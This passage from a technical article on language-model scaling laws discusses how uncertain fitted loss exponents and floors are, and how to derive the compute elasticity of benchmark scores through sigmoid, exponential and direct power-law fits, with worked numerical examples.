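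| | E = 1.76, q = 0.167 | E = 1.60, q = 0.138 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at 10^19 FLOP (nats) | 2.925 | 2.925 |
| Loss at 10^20 FLOP | 2.554 | 2.564 |
| Loss at 10^21 FLOP | 2.301 | 2.301 |
| Loss at 10^25 FLOP | 1.876 | 1.796 |
| Elasticity of total loss at 10^25 FLOP | −0.010 | −0.015 |

Between 10^19 and 10^21 FLOP, the two curves differ by at most about 0.01 nats, which a little noise could hide. But at 10^25 FLOP, their elasticities differ by almost half. The second curve reaches a loss of 1.876 with one-twelfth as much compute as the first.

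Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, studied this problem with a search that establishes how close a fit is to the best possible, which ordinary searches from a set of starting points cannot do. Their program divides the possible parameter values into boxes and calculates a limit on how well any values in each box could fit. It discards boxes that can't beat the best fit found so far and splits the rest into smaller ones.

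One synthetic example uses ten noisy data points between 10^17 and 10^21 FLOP, generated from a curve that changes slope partway. Two fits were within 1 percent of the lowest possible fitting error, but at 300 times the largest run, they differed 74.6-fold in the compute needed to reach a given loss. The curve was designed to be ambiguous, so the example proves that such cases exist but not that they are common.

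They used real training runs to study a different question. They took four published sets of runs, including those for Chinchilla and Llama 3, and fitted them with the standard method from 3,125 starting points. They then looked for other fits that matched the data at least as well as the one the method returned. At 300 times the largest run, the most extreme of these fits differed 14-fold to 146-fold in the compute needed for a target loss, depending on the dataset. But the standard fits had errors 2 to 180 percent above the lowest possible, so part of that spread comes from poor optimization. Fits close to the true optimum might differ less. Nobody yet knows how much less, because certifying the range of near-optimal fits for these five-parameter laws required too much computation.

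The result is still a serious warning about published exponents, since most of them came from this kind of search. Using more starting points usually helps, but on the Llama 3 data, 32 starting points found a better fit than 3,125. Certifying a range for L = E + K·C^(−q) should be quick, because the law has only three parameters. For a law of that size, Mlodozeniec and Frei found each end of the certified range in less than a minute.

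### Whether the equation is right

Even an equation that fits the data perfectly can mislead if it has the wrong form. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, trained about 1,000 models and found that the benefit of more data depends on model size, whereas in the Chinchilla law it is the same at every size. Their law, called Farseer, keeps a power law in training tokens but lets its coefficient and exponent vary with model size. They tested it on larger runs, including a model with 25 billion parameters, and its average error was 0.50 percent, compared with 2.68 percent for the Chinchilla law.

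The Farseer law does not give a single value of q, so the elasticity has to be calculated numerically, as the percentage change in the lowest achievable loss when the compute budget increases by 1 percent.

The Skaling law of Videau and colleagues makes a smaller change to the Chinchilla law, adding only the power k:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k.

The best split between parameters and tokens keeps the same algebraic form, so the reducible loss is still a power of compute, with q = k·αβ/(α+β). When Videau and colleagues fitted both laws to the Farseer runs, the Chinchilla form gave a q of about 0.127 and a floor of 0.45, while the Skaling form gave a q of about 0.072 and a floor of 0.03. They do not believe the real floor is close to zero, since their data cannot separate it from a slowly falling term.

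The Chinchilla and Skaling laws fit the data about equally well, explaining 99.5 and 99.8 percent of the variation in loss. Predicting runs left out of the fit is a much better test. Videau and colleagues grouped the Farseer runs by their ratio of tokens to parameters and held back the eight largest in each group. For ratios near the optimum, the average error was 3.47 percent for the Chinchilla law and 0.88 percent for the Skaling law. A plain power law in compute with a floor, fitted separately to each ratio, had the lowest error, at 0.77 percent.

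To estimate a compute elasticity, an analyst who can choose which models to train could keep the ratio of tokens to parameters near its optimum and fit L = E + K·C^(−q) directly, without modelling parameters and data separately. But the analyst could not tell from this fit whether the chosen ratio was the best one.

The evidence for the more complicated Farseer law is mixed. In tests by Videau and colleagues, it predicted runs with more data less accurately than the Chinchilla law did. On the Farseer runs themselves, its error was 4.13 percent, against 1.98 percent for the Chinchilla law. Part of the problem may be that the law's nine parameters are hard to fit, since Videau and colleagues could not find a much better fit even with Li and colleagues' own fitting procedure.

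The choice of equation also matters less for some datasets. On the original Chinchilla runs and on code, k was between about 0.77 and 0.90, closer to 1, where the Skaling law becomes the Chinchilla law. Barkeshli and colleagues fitted a small neural network to the Chinchilla runs instead of an equation. Its average squared error on held-out runs was almost half that of the Chinchilla law, but q changed only from 0.178 to 0.16.

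### Can an exponent be reused for another model?

Someone with only a few training runs may want to use a published value of q. Whether that is reasonable depends on what determines the exponent.

Liu and Gore argue that general mechanisms fix the loss exponent for all current language models. In their account, the reducible loss has three main sources. Incomplete training adds an error proportional to training time to the power −1/3. They attribute this exponent to how softmax, the function that turns a model's outputs into probabilities, behaves when a few tokens are much more likely than the rest. Limited width adds an error proportional to 1/width, because the model stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with one another. Limited depth adds an error proportional to 1/depth, because the layers make similar small corrections whose errors average out.

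The number of parameters, N, is proportional to width squared times depth. If width and depth grow together, each grows as N^(1/3), so the error from limited size falls as N^(−1/3). When each training step uses new text, training time is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, which makes the data exponent 1/3 as well. The loss exponent q then satisfies 1/q = 3 + 3, so q = 1/6. Data and architecture would change only the coefficients and the floor.

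There is some direct evidence for an exponent near 1/3. Liu and Gore let the time exponent vary for four models in the open Pythia family and found values between 0.31 and 0.37. The published and corrected Chinchilla data exponents, 0.28 and 0.37, lie on either side of 1/3. The evidence on width and depth is weaker because the Pythia models cover a limited range of sizes. The law fits well with its exponents fixed at 1/3, but this is also weak support because the trade-off with E lets a range of exponents fit well.

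The older view is that exponents depend on the data. If some patterns in language are much more common than others and models learn the common ones first, the loss will fall at a rate set by how quickly the frequencies decline. One such theory, which Liu and Gore cite, predicts a data exponent of 0.14 to 0.19 from the statistics of language.

Barkeshli and colleagues tested the role of data by training small transformers on text of varying complexity. The simplest came from a bigram model, in which each token depends only on the one before. They also used text generated by one-layer and two-layer transformers:

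| Training text | Size exponent | Data exponent | Implied q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigram model | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| One-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.24 |

The last column applies αβ/(α+β) to the average exponents, so it is approximate. These results are evidence against an exponent that is the same for all data, but most of the variation is between bigram text and the other datasets. The same experiments also count against the older view, because models trained on random walks through a network of points followed power laws even though the data contained none.

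Liu and Gore could reply that their mechanism requires a few next tokens to be much more likely than the others, and that bigram text is unusually unpredictable, with an estimated entropy of 5.40 nats against 3.18 for real text. They suggest that exponents depend on the data early in training and settle at 1/3 later. This could reconcile the findings, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because one can always say that a model with a different exponent has not yet reached the later stage.

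If Liu and Gore are right, an analyst can set q to 1/6 and use a few runs to estimate only E and K, which would remove most of the ambiguity about the floor. If the exponent depends on the training data, a borrowed q will be wrong for a model trained on different text, and the error will carry over into the estimate of E. Estimates of q for ordinary language in the studies above range from about 0.07 to 0.21, partly because the studies use different equations. It is reasonable to include 1/6 among several values, but the evidence is too weak to assume it is correct.

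Neither view justifies borrowing the elasticity of total loss, because that elasticity also depends on E and K, which both sides expect to differ between models.

### Report a range at the target scale

Reporting the range of local elasticities at the scale of interest, calculated from every fit that passes the checks, is more informative than quoting q with an error bar. The error bar is of little use because a different q usually comes with a different E that offsets it within the range of the data.

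The Farseer runs provide an example. Under both of Videau and colleagues' fits, a model with 2 billion parameters trained on 83 billion tokens, which takes about 10^21 FLOP, has a loss of about 0.86 bits per character. With the Chinchilla form, 0.41 of this is reducible, so the elasticity is −0.127 × 0.41/0.86 ≈ −0.061. With 10,000 times the compute, the reducible part shrinks to 0.13 and the total to 0.58, and the elasticity becomes −0.028. The same steps for the other fits give:

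| Fit to the Farseer runs | q | Floor as share of loss at 10^21 FLOP | Elasticity at 10^21 | Elasticity at 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Gore, q fixed at 1/6 | 0.167 | 75% | −0.041 | −0.011 |
| Chinchilla form | 0.127 | 52% | −0.061 | −0.028 |
| Skaling form | 0.072 | 3% | −0.070 | −0.067 |

The largest elasticity is 1.7 times the smallest at 10^21 FLOP and six times the smallest at 10^25. The data cover 10^21, so more runs near that scale could settle the disagreement there. The disagreement at 10^25 comes mostly from the floor, and only much larger runs could show which fit is right. The Skaling law predicted held-out runs better, which is a reason to give it more weight, but those runs went no further than about 4 × 10^21 FLOP.

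A fair summary of the loss exponent from these runs would be "between −0.01 and −0.07 at 10^25 FLOP, extrapolated from runs about 2,500 times smaller". If each 1 percent reduction in total loss raised a capability measure by 9 percent, the compute elasticity of that measure would be between about 0.1 and 0.6.

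## Carry the loss elasticity through to a benchmark score

The 9 percent in that calculation was invented. For a real benchmark, how strongly the score depends on loss has to be estimated from data, and it changes as the score rises. The same cut in loss can add many points for a model in the middle of the scale and hardly any for one that already answers nearly everything correctly.

### The two-stage method

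Researchers usually fit a scaling law from training compute to loss, then separately fit a curve from loss to benchmark score. Putting the predicted loss into the second curve gives a predicted score for any amount of compute, and the slope of that prediction gives the elasticity.

Estimating benchmark scores from loss, rather than directly from compute, is useful because small models do no better than chance on hard benchmarks. Scores around 25 percent on a four-option test show no trend to extrapolate, but the same models' loss still falls as compute increases. The fit between loss and score can also include models that other people trained, since it requires only those two numbers for each model.

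*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) uses this method to forecast the largest Llama 3 model's accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions. Meta's researchers first related compute to loss on the correct answers, using small models trained with up to 10^22 FLOP. They then fitted an S-shaped curve from that loss to accuracy, adding the older Llama 2 models to cover higher scores. The largest Llama 3 model used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 3,800 times as much as the largest of the small runs. The forecast was only slightly too low, which is a good result for such a long extrapolation, but it covers one model on one benchmark.

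*Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the two-step fit as the traditional approach and notes that the fitted S-curve can depend on the fitting program's starting values and settings. As with the loss law, the remedy is to run the fit from many starting points and compare the results.

### An exponential link for average error

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of web text. They compared each model's loss with its average error on 17 tasks, including reading comprehension and common-sense questions, and found that the results followed

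error = c − b·e^(−γL).

For models trained on a collection called RedPajama, c is 0.857, b is 2.21 and γ is 0.715. Since perplexity is e^L, the last term is b times perplexity to the power −γ. Write S for accuracy, which is 1 − error, and S₀ for 1 − c, the accuracy that the curve approaches at very high loss. The part of accuracy above S₀ is then a power of perplexity, and the elasticity of perplexity to compute is −q·(L − E), so the chain rule gives

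elasticity of (S − S₀) = γ·q·(L − E).

Their loss law for RedPajama has E = 1.84 and q = 0.136. For a model with 6.9 billion parameters and 138 billion training tokens, or about 5.7 × 10^21 FLOP, it gives a loss of 2.46 nats, which is 0.62 above the floor. The link converts this loss to an accuracy of 52.4 percent, which is 38.1 points above S₀ = 14.3 percent. The elasticity of those 38.1 points is 0.715 × 0.136 × 0.62 ≈ 0.060, so one percent more compute adds about 0.023 points. That is 0.044 percent of 52.4, so the elasticity of accuracy is 0.044.

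S₀ is a fitted constant, not the score from guessing, which would average about 19 percent on these tasks. The curve describes models in the fitted range but fails for much weaker ones.

Gadre and colleagues forecast the average error of this 6.9-billion-parameter model from smaller models that together used about a twentieth of its compute. The forecast was off by 0.05 percent of the true value for RedPajama, and by 0.14 and 2.94 percent for the other two collections. This accuracy is partly luck, since the RedPajama forecast was off by 10.64 percent when they removed the largest of the smaller models from the fit.

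Single tasks were much harder to predict. On HellaSwag, which asks models to choose the most plausible continuation of a passage, the forecasts were off by 26 to 82 percent. Averaging probably helps because some of the noise cancels out, and because tasks become solvable at different losses, so their rises blend into one smooth curve. An elasticity from this link therefore describes the average over a set of tasks and may be badly wrong for any one of them.

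Their results also show that the method doesn't require compute-optimal models. Developers often train a small model on far more tokens than is optimal because a small model is cheaper to run. Gadre and colleagues found that as long as the ratio of tokens to parameters stays fixed, the loss exponent q is about the same at every ratio they studied closely, from 20 to 640 tokens per parameter, and only the constant K changes.

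### The sigmoid link

An exponential has no upper limit of its own, so it is a poor description of a benchmark that models are close to solving. For a single benchmark, researchers usually fit a sigmoid, the S-shaped curve σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)):

p = σ(s·(L* − L)).

Here L* is the loss at which p reaches 50 percent, and s is the steepness, the gain in log-odds per nat of loss removed. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai et al., 2024) uses a sigmoid because most scores are bounded. A model with a very high loss should score about as well as random guessing, and one with a very low loss should approach the maximum, so the curve needs to flatten at both ends, as a sigmoid does.

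When p is small, the sigmoid is approximately e^(s·(L* − L)), which has the shape of the exponential link with γ = s. The two links therefore differ mainly at high scores.

Gadre and colleagues mention a special case of the exponential link in which an answer counts as correct only when all ℓ of its tokens are correct. The chance of success is then roughly perplexity to the power −ℓ, so γ equals ℓ. The link should therefore be steeper for tasks that need long, exact answers than for tasks that need a single word.

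### Correcting for guessing

The p in the sigmoid runs from 0 to 1, but accuracy on a multiple-choice test starts at the guessing rate, g. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share p of the questions and guesses the rest. Its expected accuracy is

S = g + (1 − g)·p, so p = (S − g)/(1 − g).

On a four-option test, an accuracy of 40 percent becomes a chance-corrected score p of 0.15/0.75, or 20 percent. For two-option questions g is 0.5, and when the model has to write the answer itself g is usually 0. In terms of raw accuracy S, the log-odds of p are ln((S − g)/(1 − S)). If a benchmark has a ceiling below 100 percent, perhaps because some of its official answers are wrong, the ceiling replaces the 1 in the formula for p. Xiao and colleagues estimate the floor and the ceiling from the data.

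The chance correction magnifies relative noise when accuracy is near the guessing rate. A model with a true accuracy of 28.5 percent on 1,000 four-option questions has a standard error of about 1.4 points. Its chance-corrected score is 4.7 percent with a standard error of 1.9 points, or 40 percent of the score. Some weak models score below the guessing rate, which makes p negative and its log-odds undefined. Fitting g + (1 − g)·σ(s·(L* − L)) to the raw accuracies is safer than converting every score first.

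### Deriving the elasticity

Three formulas follow from the sigmoid link and the loss law L = E + K·C^(−q). The loss law says that a unit increase in ln C lowers the loss at a rate of q·(L − E) nats. Each nat is worth s units of log-odds, so

gain in log-odds per unit of ln C = s·q·(L − E).

The slope of a sigmoid with respect to its log-odds is p·(1 − p), which gives

gain in score per unit of ln C = s·q·(L − E)·p·(1 − p).

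Dividing by p turns this into a proportional gain, which is the compute elasticity of the chance-corrected score:

ε = s·q·(L − E)·(1 − p).

The loss may be in nats per token or any other unit, provided that s is measured per unit of the same loss.

Near the floor, the elasticity is high because the score is small, so a two-point gain from 2 to 4 percent doubles it. Near the ceiling, the model already answers most questions, and a model at 95 percent can improve its score by at most about 5 percent, however much compute it gets. Points gained per tenfold increase in compute peak in the middle of the scale, where a slightly better model could answer many of the remaining questions. Near the floor, most questions are still too hard for that.

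### A worked example

The following example is illustrative. It takes the loss law L = 1.76 + 1,710·C^(−1/6) from Liu and Gore's fit and an invented benchmark with s = 10 and L* = 2.0. At 10^23 FLOP, the calculation goes as follows:

1. C^(−1/6) is 0.0001468, so the reducible loss is 0.251 nats and the total is 2.011.
2. The log-odds are 10 × (2.0 − 2.011) = −0.11, so p is 47.3 percent.
3. The gain in log-odds per unit of ln C is 10 × (1/6) × 0.251 ≈ 0.418.
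4. The elasticity is 0.418 × (1 − 0.473) ≈ 0.22.

The same steps give the other rows:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss (nats) | Score p | Log-odds gain per unit of ln C | Points gained from the next tenfold increase | Elasticity of p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 2.301 | 4.7% | 0.90 | 17.0 | 0.86 |
| 10^22 | 2.128 | 21.7% | 0.61 | 25.6 | 0.48 |
| 10^23 | 2.011 | 47.3% | 0.42 | 19.3 | 0.22 |
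| 10^24 | 1.931 | 66.6% | 0.29 | 10.9 | 0.095 |
| 10^25 | 1.877 | 77.5% | 0.19 | 5.8 | 0.044 |
| 10^26 | 1.839 | 83.3% | 0.13 | 3.2 | 0.022 |

The elasticity falls by a factor of almost 40, although neither the benchmark nor the training recipe changes. Most of the fall comes from the reducible loss, which shrinks by a factor of 6.8, and the share of questions still to be gained, 1 − p, which shrinks by a factor of 5.7.

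The points gained from each tenfold increase in compute rise at first and then fall, peaking at a score of about 34 percent and 3 × 10^22 FLOP. The peak would come at exactly 50 percent if each increase removed the same number of nats of loss, but each removes fewer than the last, so the peak comes earlier.

The formulas give local rates, so for large steps it is best to calculate the score at both ends of the step. At 10^24 FLOP, the local rate is 0.285 × 0.666 × 0.334 ≈ 0.063 per unit of ln C. Applying that rate to a tenfold increase in compute gives a gain of 14.6 points, but the actual gain is 10.9 points.

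Skipping the correction for guessing changes both the size of the elasticity and how it varies with compute. If this benchmark had four options per question, raw accuracy at 10^21 FLOP would be 28.5 percent, and the points from guessing would make every proportional gain smaller. The elasticity of raw accuracy is ε·(1 − g)·p/S, which comes to 0.11 at 10^21 FLOP instead of 0.86. It then rises to 0.19 at 10^22 and falls to 0.13 at 10^23. Two analysts could therefore disagree about whether the same models show rising or falling returns to compute because only one of them corrected for guessing.

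For a benchmark near its ceiling, the error rate is more informative than the score. The error rate's elasticity is −s·q·(L − E)·p, since p and 1 − p swap roles. At 10^26 FLOP, one percent more compute raises the score by only 0.02 percent but cuts the error rate by 0.11 percent.

### How errors in the loss affect the score

A small error in the predicted loss can become a large error in the score. With s = 10, an error of 0.01 nats changes the log-odds by 0.1, which moves a score near 50 percent by 2.5 points and a score near 5 percent by half a point.

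Uncertainty about the loss floor has a larger effect. The curve with E = 1.60 and q = 0.138 fits losses between 10^19 and 10^21 FLOP almost as well as the one with E = 1.76 and q = 1/6. At 10^25 FLOP, the two curves predict losses of 1.796 and 1.877, which the same link converts to scores of 88 and 77 percent. The score elasticities are 0.031 and 0.044. The curve that predicts the lower loss gives the lower score elasticity because it puts the model closer to the ceiling.

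*Hinted Scaling Laws* (Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) tested the two-stage method on Delphi, a series of openly available models trained with up to 10^23 FLOP. The benchmark was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The paper measured loss on the worked solutions in bits per byte, which uses base-2 logarithms and averages over bytes of text instead of tokens.

When they fitted both stages to the smaller models alone, the forecast was a nearly flat line at zero, and it missed the largest model's score by 16 to 24 percentage points. Lower loss could not raise the forecast because the link had been fitted only to near-zero scores. Adding eleven stronger models from other developers fixed the link. The forecasts were still poor when the loss law had to extrapolate far, because the largest model was near the steepest part of the sigmoid, where small errors in loss change the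 score most. Van Adrichem and colleagues point out that a developer training the most capable model in the world would have no stronger models to add.

An analyst should therefore check that the models used to link loss to benchmark score cover a wide range of scores, including some near the target. Xiao and colleagues did this by adding well-trained open models, because most of the small models they had trained to fit the loss law scored no better than guessing.

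### Why the loss should come from the task

In the worked example, no amount of compute takes the score above about 92 percent. The loss can't fall below 1.76, so the log-odds can't rise above 10 × (2.0 − 1.76) = 2.4, and σ(2.4) ≈ 0.92. With the lower floor of 1.60, the limit would be 98 percent.

There is no good reason for such a limit. The floor reflects how unpredictable ordinary text is, which has little to do with whether a model can answer an exam question with one correct answer. This is one reason to measure the loss on the task itself, as Meta did in its forecast by measuring the loss on the correct answers.

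Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, studied how loss on a task relates to loss on the training text. They trained 528 models on six datasets and found that the two losses follow a shifted power law:

task loss = E_task + K_task·(L − E)^κ.

The task has its own floor, E_task, and its own exponent, κ. The fits extrapolated well to models trained with 20 times as much compute as the largest model fitted. Since L − E falls as compute to the power −q, the reducible task loss falls as compute to the power −κq. The three formulas therefore still hold, with κq in place of q and the reducible task loss in place of L − E. s and L* must be refitted because they now refer to a different loss.

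For tasks such as HellaSwag and ARC-Easy, κ was often below 1, which Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe as increasing returns: each further nat off the training loss lowers the task loss by more than the one before. Returns to compute still diminish, because each nat also requires more compute than the one before. With q = 1/6 and κ = 0.6, for example, κq is 0.1, so each tenfold increase in compute removes 21 percent of the reducible task loss, compared with 32 percent of the reducible training loss.

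The lowest task loss a model can reach depends on its training data, so a model trained on English prose may never reach the loss on code that a model trained on code would reach. Task loss also depends on which tokens are scored. Xiao and colleagues warn that, on multiple-choice questions, loss on the correct option alone leaves out the wrong ones. A model can assign the correct option a higher probability than before and still assign a higher probability to a wrong option, if that option's probability has risen more. They instead put all the options in the prompt and measured the loss on a written analysis followed by the answer.

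### Shrinking gains in log-odds

In the worked example, the gains from compute shrink even on the log-odds scale, which has no upper bound, so the limits of the 0-to-100 scale can't fully explain the falling elasticity. The gain per unit of ln C is s·q·(L − E), and each tenfold increase in compute multiplies L − E by 10^(−1/6) ≈ 0.68. Successive tenfold increases therefore add 1.72, 1.17, 0.80, 0.54 and 0.37 units of log-odds.

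This conflicts with any capability index that rises linearly with log compute, as the index of Ho and colleagues does in their fits to the LLaMA models. They model the log-odds of a benchmark score as α·(I − D), where I is the capability index. If I rises by k per unit of ln C, the log-odds rise by αk per unit of ln C, regardless of model size.

The disagreement is hard to see over a short range of compute but large over a long one. If every tenfold increase from 10^21 FLOP added 1.72 units of log-odds, as the first does, the score at 10^26 FLOP would be 99.6 percent instead of 83.3 percent.

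Part of the conflict could come from the loss law. The estimate of q = 1/6 is uncertain, and with q = 0.072, the lowest estimate from the Farseer runs, the gain in log-odds would shrink by only 15 percent per tenfold increase in compute. That is much harder to distinguish from a straight line. Meta's Llama 3 forecast related loss to compute with a straight line and no floor. Such a line implies a constant gain in log-odds if it is drawn against log compute. The real model scored slightly higher than the forecast.

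The sigmoid link could also be wrong. It assumes that each nat of loss reduction raises log-odds by the same amount at every loss, but the last few hundredths of a nat above the floor may raise them more per nat. If log-odds rose in proportion to −ln(L − E) instead of −L, every tenfold increase in compute would add the same amount to the log-odds, and the chain would agree exactly with a straight-line index. The two links look similar over a narrow range of losses, so a good fit to small models doesn't show which one to use at frontier scale.

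## Check that loss predicts the score, and fit the score to compute if it does not

The sigmoid link and its elasticity formulas assume that a model's loss determines its benchmark score. This holds for some benchmarks but not others, and an analyst can check it using only each model's loss and score. Where it fails, the analyst can fit the score directly to compute.

### How often a simple link fits

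Gadre and colleagues forecast the average error over 17 tasks well, but forecast the error on individual tasks badly. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalyzed that project's results for 46 individual tasks. They counted a task as predictable if its scores lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, such as exponentiating it. Only 18 of the 46, or 39 percent, met this standard. On the other 28, scores got worse as loss fell, changed direction partway, scattered widely, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose sharply.

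The paper gives no numerical cut-off for a close fit, so the 39 percent depends partly on judgement. That figure also understates how often loss is useful, because a sigmoid fits tasks whose scores rise suddenly better than a straight line does, and most analysts would use a sigmoid for a single benchmark.

Small changes in the experiment could alter or reverse a trend. Lourie and colleagues compared results on ten of the tasks with those from DataDecide, a separate public collection of models with 20 million to 1 billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, scores in the first project changed direction as loss fell, but DataDecide scores followed a clean trend. The projects used different prompts, model designs and numbers of answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, a trend appeared in the first project, whose models varied more, but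 not in DataDecide, where the losses covered too narrow a range.

The relation between loss and score also depends on the text used to measure loss. When loss was measured on web text, models trained on RedPajama did better on CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, than models with the same loss trained on C4, another web collection. When loss was measured on computer code, the C4 models did better at the same loss.

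In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested the sigmoid on 66 tasks. They fitted one curve per task to 144 training runs, covering six model sizes and 24 training datasets, and then predicted the scores of new runs. They used each new model's true loss, so none of the error came from forecasting loss. The predictions were still off by 3.56 percentage points on average, about a third of the 10.9 points that a tenfold increase in compute added at 10^24 FLOP in the earlier worked example. On BoolQ the error was 6.5 points, hardly better than the 7.0 points from always guessing the task's average score.

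They reduced the average error to 1.99 points with a neural network that took the losses on individual tokens as input. The comparison favours the network, because it was also given scores from the first fifth of each run it forecast. But a version given the same scores, with the average loss in place of the token losses, did worse, which suggests that averaging discards useful information.

### When equal loss means equal capability

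Loss can determine the score even when the shape of the link between them is hard to extrapolate. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *Small-Scale Experiments* that models trained on the same data have similar capabilities when they reach the same loss, whatever their size or architecture, even on tasks where nobody could have forecast the score from smaller models. The chain rule needs this assumption.

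The claim was tested on small transformers with up to 134 million parameters, in two designs that differed in where they placed the layers that rescale the numbers passing through the network. One design was much harder to train well, but on easy tasks such as ARC-Easy, a set of simpler school science questions, both designs fell on the same curve of accuracy against loss.

The claim rests mainly on a larger experiment. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) compared more than 6,000 checkpoints, saved copies of models at different points in training. They changed one ingredient at a time and checked whether the curve relating general loss to task loss moved. Changing the training data moved it a lot, and even removing duplicates from one dataset had a visible effect. Replacing a transformer with Mamba, a very different architecture, moved it only slightly. Model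 size, the length of text the model reads at once and the optimizer settings had little or no effect.

Their task measure was the loss on correct answers, so the experiment does not test how that loss relates to accuracy. Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Salience Vector*, provide some evidence on scores. They trained two series of models with the same architecture and data sources, varying only the proportions of web text, code, mathematics and other material. At equal compute, the two series scored differently on HellaSwag and on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. They also found different scores at equal loss among models from various developers, though those models differed in more than their data.

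Hu and colleagues' sigmoids had about four times as much error on two outside model families as on new runs of familiar models. The outside families differed in size and architecture as well as data, so this result cannot isolate the effect of data.

Pooling models trained on different data can distort an elasticity considerably. In the invented benchmark from before, each nat of loss removed adds 10 units of log-odds, and a model scores 50 percent at a loss of 2.0 nats. Suppose a better data mixture moves that midpoint to 2.05 nats. A small model trained on the old mixture, with a loss of 2.128, scores 21.7 percent. A larger one trained on the new mixture, with a loss of 2.011, scores 59.6 percent, compared with 47.3 percent for the old mixture at the same loss. A single sigmoid through both points has a steepness of 14.3 instead of 10, which overstates the effect of compute by 43 percent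 because part of the improvement came from the data.

### Sudden jumps in the score

On some benchmarks, small models do no better than chance and larger ones suddenly do well. Researchers call such abilities emergent, and they disagree about the cause.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) traces many of the jumps to harsh metrics. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts only if every one is right. Steady progress on individual tokens then looks like a jump in the score. If errors are independent, a model that gets each token right 50 percent of the time scores 0.1 percent, one at 70 percent scores 2.8 percent, and one at 90 percent scores 35 percent.

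On this account, the score's elasticity is large even below the jump. The score is token accuracy to the tenth power, so its elasticity is ten times that of token accuracy. The benchmark can't measure this elasticity because a score of 0.1 percent is only one right answer in 1,000 questions. An analyst can instead measure the elasticity of token accuracy in small models and multiply by ten.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) instead ties the jumps to thresholds in loss. A model stays near chance until its training loss falls below a certain value. If so, extra compute adds nothing to the score until the loss reaches that threshold, and a smoother metric would not reveal the elasticity beyond it. With a threshold of 2.1 nats, for example, the law L = 1.76 + 1,710·C^(−1/6) puts the start of improvement at about 1.6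 × 10^22 FLOP, and any number of smaller runs would show no gain.

Later results give each side some support. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that the Mamba models never beat chance on ARC Challenge, yet their loss on the correct answers kept falling along a smooth curve. So measurable progress can come before the score moves. But you can't tell from this loss when accuracy will start to rise, because it leaves out the wrong options. Lourie and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which some jumps remained "stubbornly emergent", and they conclude in their 2026 paper that well-chosen metrics remove some of the irregularity but not all of it.

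Analysts therefore cannot safely assume that a jump is an artefact of the metric. They can use a smoother measure to justify an elasticity below the jump only if they know how that measure relates to the actual score, as they do in the ten-token example. Otherwise they need some models above the jump.

### Fitting the score directly to compute

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skip the loss and relate the score to compute with the equation

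−ln Q = A·C^(−α),

where Q is the score after correction for guessing, and A and α are constants fitted for each benchmark. As compute grows, −ln Q shrinks towards zero and Q rises along an S-shaped curve towards 100 percent. Taking logarithms again gives ln(−ln Q) = ln A − α·ln C, so the runs should form a straight line with slope −α when ln(−ln Q) is plotted against ln C.

They trained 130 models at Apple, with up to 17 billion parameters, on up to about 350 billion tokens of web text, code and mathematics. The twelve benchmarks covered general knowledge, language, mathematics and programming. For the main test, they used 20 tokens per parameter and fitted the law to runs between 3 × 10^18 and 6 × 10^21 FLOP. They left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance because those were too noisy. They then predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times the compute of the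 largest fitted run.

The average error was 2.0 percentage points, or 4.7 percent of the score. The relative error ranged from 0.6 percent on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 13.4 percent on LBPP, a programming benchmark. A more flexible curve, whose slope can change partway, had an average error of 2.5 points. Each curve was more accurate on six of the twelve benchmarks, so the simpler curve's advantage is small.

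The comparison with the two-stage method was more one-sided:

| Method | Average error (points) | Average error (share of score) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct power law | 1.5 | 2.0% |
| Direct law with a change of slope | 2.0 | 2.7% |
| Through loss, sigmoid link | 4.7 | 6.4% |
| Through loss, straight-line link | 4.4 | 6.7% |

Krajewski and colleagues attribute the two-stage route's weaker predictions to compounding errors, since converting the predicted loss to a score magnifies any error in the loss. On ARC Challenge, the two-stage sigmoid fitted the smaller runs better than the direct law with a change of slope but predicted the larger runs less well, so a close fit is a poor reason to prefer one route.

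The direct law's relative error in this table is less than half its average over all twelve benchmarks. The table's figures match the average over just five of those benchmarks, all multiple-choice (ARC-Easy, ARC Challenge, SciQ, PIQA and HellaSwag). The comparison therefore appears to leave out mathematics and programming, where the direct law did worst.

The direct law also depends on the training data. When Krajewski and colleagues repeated the experiment with models trained only on C4, the law still fitted eight benchmarks well, but the models scored at chance on mathematics and code. The constants A and α apply only to the training mixture they were fitted on. The equation is also purely empirical, since nobody has yet explained why −ln Q should follow a power law.

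### The elasticity of the direct law

Differentiating −ln Q = A·C^(−α) with respect to ln C gives

d(−ln Q) / d ln C = −α·A·C^(−α) = −α·(−ln Q).

Changing the sign of both sides turns the left side into d ln Q / d ln C, which is the compute elasticity of the score:

ε = α·(−ln Q).

At Q = 0.5, −ln Q is 0.693, so the elasticity is 0.69α. At Q = 0.9 it is only 0.105α, less than a sixth as much. With an illustrative α of 0.2, the formula gives:

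| Score Q | −ln Q | Elasticity | Score after ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
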